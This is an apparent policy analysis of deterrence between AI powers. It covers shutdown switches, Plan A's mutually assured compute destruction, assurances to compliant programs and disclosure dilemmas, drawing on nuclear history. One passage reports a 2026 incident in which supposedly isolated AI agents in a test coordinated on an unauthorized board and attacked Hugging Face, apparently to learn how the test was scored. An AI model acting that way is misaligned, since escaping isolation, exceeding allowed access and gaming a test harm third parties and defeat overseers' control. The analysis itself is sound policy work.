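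Mueller doubts that the United States could make its AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure rivals. The industry is large, much of it is redundant, and it belongs mainly to several private companies. If six companies could each complete a dangerous project, and a rival had a 90 percent chance of stopping any one of them, its chance of stopping all six would be 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. The government would also have to persuade or compel companies to do without backup sites, which their customers want because they keep services running after a disaster. China's government has more control over its AI industry and could make it vulnerable more easily, but it might not want to do so alone.

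Unlike a city, an AI model can be moved out of a missile's way. At 10 gigabits a second, a developer could copy a two-terabyte model to another site in about 27 minutes. Destroying the original data center would then stop the project only if the developer had nowhere else to run the copy. The program would stay vulnerable only if a rival could attack most of the chips that could run the model, including any hidden ones.

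Some kinds of protection would be easier to monitor than others. Satellites can detect a company digging a very large hole, as they detected the radar at Krasnoyarsk, but not a backup copy or a repaired software flaw. Even visible violations can take years to settle. The Soviet Union admitted that the radar was a violation six years after it was discovered. That delay did little harm because one radar could not protect a country, but a dispute that long over a fortified data center could continue until after the race to AGI had ended.

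### Replacing missiles with a switch

A joint off-switch could make vulnerability more selective. A state would give particular rivals the means to shut down its chips, instead of leaving a building open to attack by anyone with a missile.

The switch could work in two ways. The chips could run until they received a command to stop, but their owner could keep them running by blocking the command. Or they could stop unless they regularly received an encrypted message from the rival. The owner could not get around this by cutting the connection, but a technical fault could shut down harmless services. If the chance of such a fault were 0.1 percent each day, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown in a year would be about 31 percent.

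The main advantage of a shutdown switch is that a mistake would do much less harm. A state that wrongly bombed a data center might start a war, while one that wrongly switched it off could apologize and switch it back on. But because using the switch carries so little risk, a rival might use it on weak evidence. With C = 1, q = 0.9 and L = 100, the strike point is about 0.01. A company whose computers stopped every few weeks would want to remove the switch, and a government might suspect that its rival was using shutdowns to win an unrelated trade dispute.

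The two governments would also have to decide who could use the switch. A cheating state could veto its own shutdown if both had to agree, but letting either act alone would allow each to blackmail the other. As a compromise, either government could order a pause of, say, three days, and a jointly chosen panel would have to approve anything longer. This would help only if a dangerous project could not finish in the time that remained after the pause.

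### Plan A and Mutually Assured Compute Destruction

The most detailed version of this idea is in Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes the plan's system of Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and the chips there would need "continue" messages from China to keep running. China would put its data centers in Canada, and its chips would need the same messages from the United States. If either country broke the deal, the other would stop sending messages and destroy the violator's data centers.

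The plan needs this threat because the plan would pause software progress from about 2030 while letting computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that could follow from automated AI research, about five times as fast. On Forethought's figures, an explosion that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day in 2040. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, which defends the plan, also treats a breakdown of the deal as a bigger risk than secret projects.

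Forethought raises three doubts about whether the threat would work:

- The other country might take days to detect a violation, by which time the cheater could have finished or copied its model elsewhere.
- The cheater could send troops to defend its data centers and secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips.
- The other country might decide not to carry out the threat.

Forethought is most concerned about the third. Under mutual assured destruction, a country would leave a cheater's data centers alone so that its own survived, but Plan A needs the country to attack them. To stop the cheater from rebuilding, the country would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy.

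Destroying the data centers would also weaken China relative to the United States. Under the plan, China would have a little over half as much computing power as the United States by 2040. But each country would also keep some chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal. If both lost everything else, China would have a tenth as much computing power as the United States. Chinese leaders who caught the Americans cheating would therefore have to choose between racing from slightly behind and destroying the data centers, which would leave them much further behind. They would probably choose destruction only if they feared an uncontrolled AI system more than American dominance.

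Hidden chips would also weaken the threat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the planners' estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent of the 20.2 million advanced chips that Epoch AI counted would be about 300,000 chips. If one state had all of them working at a single site, it could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over five weeks, and its rival would not know where to attack.

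The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how each country could destroy the other's computing power but not how the two would make decisions together. This gap is serious because a government that has to decide within hours whether an anomaly is a violation needs to know what counts as one and whom to call. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb data centers automatically after a violation, which would make the threat more believable. But a false alarm could then destroy much of both countries' economies before anyone had checked it.

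Forethought would rather begin by banning new chips and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. That would leave less computing power for a cheater to exploit, and less to destroy. Governments could allow more chips later if the shutdown system proved reliable, but they would find it very hard to give up valuable existing data centers. However, more computing power may let developers build systems whose reasoning people can read, and these could be safer than smaller, more opaque ones.

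### Giving more countries a switch

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy extends MAIM beyond two powers. An international organization would gather most of the world's most advanced AI chips in a few secure facilities and supervise AI development there. It could punish violations by restricting a member's access to models or computing power. A large enough minority of member states, perhaps 30 percent, could also vote to shut down the facilities. As a last resort, any state with the means could attack the facilities, which would be in remote areas.

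Concentrating the chips would answer part of Mueller's objection, because a few shared sites are easier to keep vulnerable than a large private industry. The low voting threshold would also stop the United States and China from protecting a dangerous project by agreeing to ignore it, since any six members of a 20-member organization could force a shutdown. But the same six could threaten a shutdown to get a larger share of the computing power, and other members might then look for ways to disable the switch. Governments would also have to take control of chips that cost companies hundreds of billions of dollars.

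The strategy offers smaller powers more than MAIM does, since a country without long-range missiles would still have a vote. But it would be hard to start. European countries would first form a coalition of the willing and warn the leading AI powers that they might intervene if AI research passed deliberately ambiguous thresholds. The system is meant to make everyone feel safer, but it would begin with threats, and the leading powers might fortify their data centers before agreeing to join.

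### What would settle the question

Governments could test the shutdown switch on a small cluster of chips in a neutral country. One team would try to keep the chips running after a shutdown order, and another would try to copy a model to a site outside the switch's reach. If copying took half an hour and a shutdown took six hours, the rival could not rely on the switch, whatever the terms of the agreement. Running the cluster for a year would also show how often it shut down by mistake.

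Crisis exercises could test whether leaders would wait. Researchers could present several groups of officials with the same suspicious program and change only how vulnerable it would be next month. If the groups attacked mainly when they expected their chance of success to fall, a ban on hardening would be worth including in an agreement. If they attacked exposed programs more often even when the programs' vulnerability was not about to change, the ban would endanger the states that obeyed it.

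Soviet and American records could help resolve the older dispute. If they show that leaders in the 1970s dropped plans for a first strike, or felt less need for one, because the other side's cities remained exposed, that would strengthen the case that vulnerability can reassure governments. If they mainly show that engineers could not make the interceptors work, negotiators should expect a ban on hardening to fail once someone finds a cheap way to protect a data center.

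## Whether a promise to spare compliant programs can be believed

A state that limits its AI program, admits inspectors or leaves its data centers unprotected gives up some of its safety. To do this under threat, it needs to believe that its rival will then leave the program alone. The rival's promise to do so is called an assurance.

The strategist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat works only if the target can avoid the harm by complying. Someone who says "stop or I'll shoot" is also promising not to shoot a person who stops. A target who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

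Let a be the probability that the rival attacks a program whose owner defies its demands, and b the probability that it attacks one whose owner complies. Let H be the harm from an attack and K the cost of complying. Complying is the better choice when

(a − b) × H > K.

The table uses illustrative figures, with K = 30.

| Situation | a | b | H | (a − b) × H | Does the state comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
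| Moderate threat, trusted promise | 0.6 | 0.1 | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| Stronger threat, doubtful promise | 0.8 | 0.6 | 100 | 20 | No |
| The same, but an attack would do twice the harm | 0.8 | 0.6 | 200 | 40 | Yes |

In the second row, the rival makes its threat more believable but loses the state's compliance, because its promise becomes less believable at the same time.

### Why a stronger threat can weaken the promise

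The steps a government takes to make its threat credible can make its promise to withhold punishment less credible, a problem Pauly (2024) calls the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks on AI projects, partly by exploiting unknown flaws in the phones and office software that developers use. Those tools would make a threat of sabotage more believable, but they would work just as well against a program that complied.

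Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, gives several reasons why a government might punish a target that has complied:

- It may have made its demands only as cover for an attack it had already decided on.
- It may have attached several demands to the same punishment. South Africa's leaders saw little point in giving up nuclear weapons in the 1980s because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway.
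- Its allies or its own legislature may want more than it does, and may be able to punish the target themselves.
- The target's concessions may reveal something that changes its mind.

The last of these is a particular danger for AI because a developer that opens its laboratory to show it is obeying the rules may reveal a better model than the rival expected. Pauly suggests that the threatening government can reduce this fear by first telling the target what the government already knows. It can also attach each demand to a separate punishment and restrain others who might attack.

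An imperfect promise can be enough. Pauly counts 21 attempts to force states to limit their nuclear programs, 15 of which won some concession. He does not treat this success rate as evidence for his theory, and one of his cases counts against the theory. After the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work without receiving an assurance. This may be because a severe enough threat can make even a doubtful promise worth trying, as in the third row of the table. But Iran also moved some of the work into activities that were easier to deny. If an AI developer did the same, its rival would know less about the program than before.

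### Libya's bargain

In 2003, Libya was secretly buying equipment to enrich uranium from a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, wanted relief from American sanctions, but he feared that admitting to the program would give the United States an excuse to attack. Pauly describes how American and British officials gradually persuaded him otherwise. In October they seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya, then told the Libyans privately instead of announcing it. They later produced a recording of Khan discussing the program with the Libyan official who ran it. Qaddafi could see that a confession would reveal little they did not already know. The negotiators also kept the talks secret from Israel and from American officials who might have tried to stop a deal.

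The bargain almost failed when American troops captured Saddam Hussein that December. The threat to Qaddafi looked more real than ever, but he responded by asking for further assurances. After British Prime Minister Tony Blair telephoned him, Libya announced on 19 December that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs.

The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Libya and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. That year Britain and Libya also signed a joint letter promising not to use force against each other. In 2011, American and British aircraft helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi. Pauly compared participants' accounts of the White House meetings and found that the 2003 bargain hardly came up. Officials were trying to prevent a massacre, and only a few junior staff members asked what Iran might conclude about giving up nuclear weapons.

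A promise can therefore fail even if nobody sets out to break it, because leaders facing a new crisis may forget it or consider it irrelevant. Qaddafi might not have survived even if he had kept his program, since Libya had tested only a few centrifuges, without uranium, and was far from having a bomb. The promise also held for more than seven years. But other governments noticed how it ended. In 2018, North Korean state media said the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming and then "swallowed it up by force".

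### The American withdrawal from the Iran deal

Iran signed a nuclear deal four years after Qaddafi fell, so his fate did not discredit every later promise. Pauly argues that the deal came about partly because American negotiators carefully separated nuclear sanctions from those over missiles, terrorism and human rights. The Trump administration at first certified that Iran was complying, but in May 2018 it withdrew from the deal, reimposed the nuclear sanctions and made 12 demands, many of them unrelated to the nuclear program.

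Iran's later response to sanctions allows a rough test of the theory. Iran had made concessions between 2013 and 2015, when sanctions had cut its oil exports to just over a million barrels a day. Exports fell to that level again in mid-2018 and to less than half of it in 2020, but this time Iran expanded its uranium enrichment. Pauly argues that it did so because it no longer expected concessions to bring relief. The comparison is imperfect because the American demands had also grown and Iran may have hoped to outlast Trump.

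When President Biden tried to revive the deal in 2021, Iran asked for a written commitment that no later American government would abandon it. An American official replied that no real democracy could give one. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, complained that the Americans had violated the deal "at no cost".

The United States' withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 shows that compliance may not protect a state after a change of government in the country that made the promise. It is weaker evidence about promises not to attack, because a government must act to provide sanctions relief, often against domestic opposition, but can spare an AI program by doing nothing. The United States joined Israel in bombing Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but by then Iran had long exceeded the deal's limits.

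### The pact between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have had a similar promise in place for decades. They signed an agreement on 31 December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and it took effect in January 1991. According to the Pakistani Ministry of Foreign Affairs report *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026), the two governments have exchanged lists of these sites every 1 January since 1992. The latest exchange was the 35th in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). RNA Media's *India, Pakistan Exchange Nuclear Installations List Under 1988 Pact Despite Frozen Ties* (2026) reports that it took place even though relations had been frozen since their four-day conflict in May 2025.

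The pact thus outlasted open fighting between nuclear-armed rivals. But an exchange of lists in January does not show what restrained either air force the previous May. If commanders avoided nuclear sites, they may have been more worried about radiation or nuclear retaliation than about breaking the agreement.

The pact also requires less than an AI agreement would. NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* says that each country has questioned whether the other's list is complete, and that Pakistan has rejected Indian proposals to protect civilian and economic targets as well. The agreement has survived these disputes, perhaps because it sets no limit on either nuclear program. Neither government has to judge how close the other is to a dangerous capability before deciding whether to honor its promise. In this respect the pact is closer to Mazarr's proposed mutual non-attack pledge for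 AI than to MAIM, which would protect only programs that stay within limits.

### What counts as compliance may change

One good reason to expect a state to spare a compliant AI program is that compliance can remove the motive for an attack. If a government would attack only because it feared a rival's superintelligence project, it would have no reason to attack after the rival stopped.

This reasoning is less convincing if the government would also benefit from slowing an ordinary competitor, or if it could change its definition of a dangerous project. Even an honest government would want to tighten a limit on training as algorithms improved. Suppose two governments agree on a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for each training run, and algorithms become three times as efficient every year. After two years, the fearful government might sincerely ask for a limit one-ninth as high, but its rival, having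 met the old limit, would see a new demand.

Repeated demands can convince a target that nothing it does will be enough. In 1941, Japan offered concessions in talks over an American oil embargo. In Pauly's account, President Roosevelt answered with further conditions in September and ten more demands in November, and Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did. Japan attacked the United States the next month.

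### Several rivals, several promises

Under MAIM, a state can expect sabotage if even one rival considers its project too dangerous. A promise from Washington or Beijing would not bind Moscow, or a smaller country that feared them both. If three rivals each keep their promise with probability 0.9, and their decisions are independent, the program escapes attack with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. To raise that to 0.9, each rival would have to keep its promise with probability of about 0.97. Their decisions may not be independent, since news of a breakthrough could alarm all three at once.

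More rivals also make the threat against a defiant program stronger. But if one rival's threat is already credible, additional rivals strengthen it only a little, and they make the promise to spare compliant programs much weaker. Suppose each rival would independently attack a defiant program with probability 0.9 and a compliant one with probability 0.1. With one rival, complying reduces the risk of attack by 80 percentage points. With three it reduces the risk by 73 points, and with ten by only 35.

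American and British officials dealt with this problem in Libya by keeping possible opponents out of the talks. That would be harder with AI, because a state worried about a rival's superintelligence will be watching for signs of it whether or not anyone invites it to negotiate.

### Sabotage that looks like bad luck

A state cannot hold its rival to a promise if it cannot tell when the rival has broken it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training runs are hard to predict even without software faults, which makes sabotage hard to detect. They see this as an advantage, since covert attacks would cause less diplomatic damage than missiles. But it also makes it easier for a state to break a promise to spare compliant programs without being caught.

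Suppose a program complies and its rival therefore puts the probability of danger at only 0.05. With the decision model's starting values, attacking has an expected benefit of 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5. No government would launch missiles for that benefit if it would lose 20 by doing so, but it might order covert sabotage if it would lose only 1.

Ordinary failures can also make an honest government look guilty. Suppose a state believes there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is secretly sabotaging its training runs, and that sabotage would raise the failure rate from 20 percent to 60 percent. After one failure, the state should raise its estimate to 25 percent, and after two in a row to 50 percent. Yet two runs in a row would fail 4 percent of the time even if the rival had kept its word.

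Mazarr wants states to get better at tracing attacks. Tracing supports an assurance because it deters a government from breaking its promise and can clear a government that has kept it.

### Attacks that no government ordered

In 2026, American companies' AI agents broke into other organizations' computers. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been looking for information about how the test was scored. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported in July.

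These intrusions were not state sabotage, but a similar one at a Chinese laboratory would look like it. The American government could honestly say it had kept its promise, but Beijing would have little reason to believe it. Even OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A government that felt compelled to answer suspected sabotage within days might retaliate before anyone knew what had happened.

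An assurance that covers only deliberate acts of state would be easy to evade, because a government could order an attack and blame a malfunctioning AI system. Each government would do better to accept responsibility for intrusions by its companies' systems, whoever ordered them, and to promise to stop the intrusion, hand over the records and compensate the victim. It could then admit to an accident without admitting that it had broken its promise not to attack.

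### Making the promise more believable

Published criteria would make it harder to redefine compliance. They should include both the limit and the rule for tightening it. In the example above, the two governments could agree in advance to divide the limit by three each year unless their experts agreed on a different rate. A sudden demand to divide it by 100 would then be recognizable as a change of terms. The limit should also lie beyond what the state is already doing. A government that wants to prevent a future step only has to promise to go on doing nothing, which Pauly considers easier to believe than a promise to stop a punishment already under way. His *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* similarly recommends using military signals to deter North Korea instead of trying to compel it to disarm.

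The criteria for compliance should keep AI separate from other disputes. In 2023, Iran released five American detainees in return for access to $6 billion of its own oil revenue. After Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel that October, the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again. An AI agreement between the United States and China could fail in the same way during a crisis over Taiwan.

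The threatening state could also promise to give notice before acting, so that the other could correct a mistake or stop the disputed work. But even short notice would help a cheater that can copy its model to another site in half an hour. Notice is more practical before a missile strike on a building than before covert sabotage, which depends on surprise. The two governments could therefore ban covert sabotage of declared programs and require notice for everything else. They would give up some of MAIM's milder options in exchange for a clearer promise.

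Pauly expects assurances between equals to be more believable than those from a much stronger power, because each side can retaliate if the other cheats. India and Pakistan are in roughly this position. For AI, this protection would last only while both programs remained vulnerable to sabotage and neither state was about to gain the means to block retaliation. Relying on retaliation would also be dangerous without a reliable way to trace sabotage, because a state might mistake an ordinary training failure for an attack and respond with real sabotage.

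The threatening state will be more reluctant to sabotage a compliant program if it also benefits from that program, such as through shared medical research or access to the other state's AI services. Suppose it would gain 10 from sabotage but lose all remaining benefits from a ten-year agreement. If the benefits are 3 a year, sabotage becomes worthwhile when three years remain, because only 9 is left to lose. If the benefits instead rise steadily each year but still total 30, the last two years are worth slightly more than 10, so sabotage is not worthwhile until the final year. Rising benefits therefore protect the program for longer, but they give the threatening state less in the early years, when the two sides trust each other least.

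Joint investigation of incidents would be the best safeguard against hidden sabotage. A government that would gain 10 from breaking its promise, but lose 40 if the victim could prove it, would keep the promise only if it expected investigators to succeed more than a quarter of the time. Developers would have to preserve records of failed training runs and share them with investigators, ideally under rules that kept the rival from learning how the models worked. The United States and China could use their new channel for AI incidents to request an investigation. The Hugging Face case suggests that speed would be a problem, since METR published its findings more than six weeks after the attack, even though the company whose agents were involved had acknowledged its part.

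None of these measures would bind a future president or stop a government that believed it faced ruin. Joint investigation and responsibility for companies' agents seem the most useful places to start, because they would also help governments that had made no promise.

### How governments could test a promise

Researchers could test how easily sabotage is mistaken for ordinary failure. One team would run several hundred training jobs and secretly interfere with some of them, and a second would try to identify the sabotaged jobs from the records. If the second team caught 80 percent and rarely mistook ordinary failures for sabotage, a government that broke a promise not to commit covert sabotage would run a serious risk of being caught. If the team did little better than chance, other governments would have to take such a promise almost entirely on trust.

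Exercises with current and former officials could show how much the promise matters. Every group would face the same threat to its country's AI program. Some would receive published criteria and a right to an investigation, and others only a general statement that compliant programs were safe. If the groups given criteria and investigation rights complied much more often, negotiators should spend as much effort on the promise as on the threat. If all the groups complied at the same rate, the severity of the threat would matter more than Pauly's theory predicts.

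The historical evidence could also improve. Pauly notes that states seldom make concessions to a government they distrust, so the record contains few broken promises and many refusals that are hard to interpret. Iranian records from 2018 to 2021 would be especially useful. They might show whether Iran's leaders refused new concessions because they no longer believed American promises, or because they found the new demands unacceptable whatever the United States offered in return.

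## What leaders and laggards stand to lose by disclosing

A state that trusts its rival's promises must still decide whether to reveal how far its AI program has come. The risk of disclosing depends largely on whether the state is ahead or behind. Suppose the leader is 6 months from the AGI threshold and the laggard is 14, but each thinks the other is equally likely to be 6, 10 or 14 months away. Each will attack if it thinks the probability that its rival is within 6 months of the threshold is above 0.4, the strike point from the decision model's starting values. Now suppose both disclose and prove how far away they are.

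| | The leader discloses 6 months | The laggard discloses 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's estimate of the danger before | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Rival's estimate afterward | 1 | 0 |
| What the rival learns | If an attack takes 5 months to prepare, it has 1 month to decide | It is 8 months ahead |
| Likely response | Attack | Press on, or slow down to work more safely |

Before the laggard's disclosure, the leader had to allow for a rival as close to the threshold as itself, so any delay might have let the rival win. After the disclosure, the leader can choose to spend up to 8 months on safety without losing the lead. Albert Einstein wrote that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes him to show how uncertainty about a rival can drive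 a dangerous project.

But the laggard also loses by disclosing. The leader has less reason to make concessions to a rival that is far behind, and if it wants to keep a monopoly on AGI, it now knows it has 8 months to sabotage the laggard's program. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Meirowitz and Sartori, who argue that states keep their capabilities private to get better bargains, even when secrecy makes war more likely. They also cite a model by Bas and Coe, in which the estimated time until a state completes a weapon predicts preventive war better than the existence of its program does. The leader therefore has good reason to worry about publishing a figure of 6 months.

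### Why silence may give the leader away

The leader's silence may reveal its position through what economists call unraveling. Suppose a state's program is equally likely to be 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 months from the threshold, and the state can prove the true figure without effort or expense. If a rival assumes that a silent program is at the average of 10 months, states at 14 and 18 months will disclose to look less threatening. That leaves silent programs at 2, 6 or 10 months, an average of 6, so the state at 10 months discloses too. The average then falls to 4, and the state at 6 months discloses. Only a state at 2 months stays silent, so its rival can infer how close it is.

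This argument fails if states cannot prove their claims, because every state would then say it was 18 months away. It also weakens if rivals cannot tell whether a silent state could have proved its position. Some states might lack suitable inspection methods or be protecting unrelated military secrets. If half of all states could prove nothing for these reasons, unraveling would stop with the states at 2 and 6 months still silent. Their rivals would put the average silent program at about 8.3 months, so a leader at 6 months would seem further from AGI if it stayed silent.

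States may also stay silent because disclosure would reveal possible targets. If they dislike this as much as appearing 3 months closer to the threshold, the one 6 months away will again stay silent.

Finally, some laggards would rather look strong than reveal that they are behind. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that Soviet leaders hoped the Americans would think they were too far behind to compete and would give in to Soviet demands. Instead, the United States built missiles faster. When it discovered in 1961 that it had overestimated the Soviet arsenal, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had produced more than 1,000.

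Appearances can mislead even without a false claim. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) cites the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Cold War warships. Soviet ships carried their missiles, guns and antennas in plain view, while American ships kept superior missiles inside their hulls and looked less impressive. If AI laggards exaggerate or stay silent to seem powerful, a rival can infer less from a leader's silence but may also mistake a harmless laggard for a leader.

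### When states reveal secret capabilities

A state cannot influence a rival with a weapon the rival does not know about, but revealing the weapon may help the rival counter it. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long 2020) studies how states handle this tradeoff in long peacetime competitions, with American efforts to counter Soviet submarines as its main case. It finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability if others could duplicate it and if the adversary may be unable to counter it. A state has more reason to hide a unique capability that its adversary could counter.

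This suggests that an AI leader should be more open about a large data center than about an unusually efficient algorithm. A rival can build data centers too, and can probably already see the leader's. The algorithm may be the leader's only real advantage, and even a hint of how it works could help the rival.

The leader's reasons for disclosing or hiding its progress depend on how vulnerable it is to attack. Six months before the AGI threshold, it has a strong reason to hide its progress because the laggard can still attack. If AGI later lets the leader block attacks, it can announce its success and use that to demand concessions. A laggard that expects this will not be reassured by a period in which the leader announces nothing.

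Holmes points out that a state can reveal what a weapon can do while hiding how it works. An AI developer could similarly let a rival test a model without showing its code. This protects the developer's methods, but it would not protect a leader whose test results were themselves alarming.

### When knowing a rival's position makes a race more dangerous

Two formal models examine how information affects the risk that a developer racing to finish first will neglect safety and cause a disaster. Neither includes preventive attack.

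*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams.

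The table gives the risk of disaster with two teams, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Conditions | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ranges from 0 to 3, e = 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Capability ranges from 0 to 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, full information doubles the risk compared with private information. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if that capability is low, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. With full information, two strong teams will also take risks if they are close in capability. In the second row, enmity is lower and neglecting safety can improve a team's score more than any difference in capability can, so sharing information makes the race safer.

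Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck, which matters less as a parameter they call decisiveness rises. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 65 percent at 6 and 88 percent at 20. In one set of simulations with high enmity, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. When luck matters a great deal, neglecting safety gains a state little, and knowing the gap mostly helps because it keeps weak laggards from gambling.

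Emery-Xu and colleagues match the combinations of gap and information to historical cases.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities are private | Lower risk: South Africa's secret nuclear program | Higher risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
| Capabilities are public | Higher risk: the space race after Sputnik | Lower risk: states that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

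These cases illustrate the model more than they test it. In the missile race, for example, the large gap existed mainly in American estimates. A large, known gap is also not safe in every model. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite one by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans were working in secret and could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take. If AI follows the same pattern, public information may reduce the risk of an accident early in the race and increase it near the threshold.

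In the example of 6 and 14 months, these models and the decision model have conflicting implications for disclosure. A leader that learns it is 8 months ahead has time to be careful, which lowers the risk of an accident. But the laggard learns that it is running out of time, which raises the risk of an attack. It would be safest if the leader learned the laggard's position without the laggard learning the leader's, but the laggard has little reason to agree to that.

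### How far apart the United States and China are

The gap between the United States and China may be smaller than 8 months. The estimate in the Cipher Brief article cited earlier was two to three months, and Scher and colleagues estimated about six in 2025. Vaynman and Volpe, in the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, expect rough parity despite American export controls and point to DeepSeek models that compete with Western ones on important benchmarks.

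A leader with a six-month lead could spend three months on additional testing and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind. The 2025 estimates predate today's models, and the gap between public models can differ from the gap between each side's best models.

Suppose an American company finishes a model and holds it back for four months before releasing it. Three months after that release, a Chinese company releases an equally good model that it had finished one month before releasing it. The public gap is three months, but the Chinese company finished its model six months after the American one. If the Chinese company had also held its model back for four months, the true gap would be three months, the same as the public one.

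How far one program has lagged another on past achievements does not show how far apart they will be at the threshold. The leader may pull further ahead if it has more chips, or the laggard may overtake it by finding a better algorithm. A national average can also hide a single exceptional laboratory.

### Open models and closed laboratories

The two countries also disclose different things. Arnold notes in AI Frontiers that leading Chinese companies increasingly offer open-source models, which make their work more transparent. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, others can run the model on their own computers and test it for as long as they like. A closed American laboratory may let outsiders use a model without letting them examine it.

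Espionage partly offsets this difference. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones. American analysts may therefore know more about finished Chinese models, while Chinese spies may learn more about unfinished American ones. The unfinished models matter more to a government worried about the next few months.

A company that publishes a model may still have a better one it has not released. Chinese companies have commercial reasons to publish their models, such as attracting users, even if they also publish because they are behind and have nothing to hide, as the unraveling argument might suggest. If a company that had regularly published its best models suddenly stopped, American analysts might suspect a breakthrough when the company had only decided to charge for its work.

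### A laggard that would rather follow

The leader is in much less danger if the laggard would rather copy its work than attack it. Mueller thinks China might choose to be a "fast follower" of this kind. Beijing might expect to put AGI to better use than the Americans, or doubt that Washington could effectively control a system built by a private company.

In the decision model, a fast follower expects to lose less from being second. If this loss, L, is 30 instead of 100, the expected benefit of attacking is only 1 × 0.5 × 30 = 15, even when the laggard is certain that the leader is about to cross the AGI threshold. That is less than the cost of 20, so the laggard does not attack. The laggard's spies might instead learn from the leader's disclosure when to look for something worth stealing.

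Better security makes the leader's models harder to steal, but it may also convince the laggard that it cannot follow quickly. If L then rose to 100, the laggard would attack. Sharing some of the benefits of AGI could reduce this danger without leaving the most dangerous models unprotected. But Mueller offers the fast-follower strategy only as a possibility, and a leader that relied on it would be in serious trouble if it failed.

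### Making disclosure less lopsided

Simultaneous exchange would stop one state from reading its rival's report and then withholding its own. Each government could give a sealed report to a neutral party, which would open both at the same time. But the leader would still have to reveal that it was 6 months from the threshold. Combining the reports into one answer would not help much either. If the neutral party announced only that at least one program was within 12 months, the laggard, knowing its own program was 14 months away, would realize that the leader's program was the one within 12.

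Coarse bands work only if both states fall into the same one. If the leader reports that it is "6 to 12 months" away, the laggard is left with 6 and 10 as the only possibilities, so its estimate of the danger rises from 0.33 to 0.5 and it attacks. A report of "at least 6 months" avoids this. It could even reassure a laggard that had thought 2, 6, 10 and 14 months equally likely, by lowering its estimate from 0.5 to 0.33. But the leader would leave that band almost immediately unless it paused.

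Equal ceilings would let both governments give the same answer for longer. The leader would stop at an agreed level while the laggard caught up. In the example, the leader would lose its 8-month lead, and a ceiling only 6 months from the threshold would leave each state alarmed by the other. If one of them then broke the agreement, the two would be racing from nearly equal positions, which is especially dangerous in the models when decisiveness is high. The ceiling should therefore be well short of the threshold, and the two governments would have to agree on it before the leader passed that ceiling.

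Compensation gives the laggard a reason to accept being behind. Once it knows that the leader is 6 months away, attacking has an expected benefit of 50 and a loss of 20, so the leader would have to offer more than 30 in benefits that the laggard would forfeit by attacking. *The IAEA Solution* models a similar bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. If the rewards of leading are high, the bargain can prevent a race only when the gap is neither too large nor too small, because a laggard that is nearly level would rather compete and a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share.

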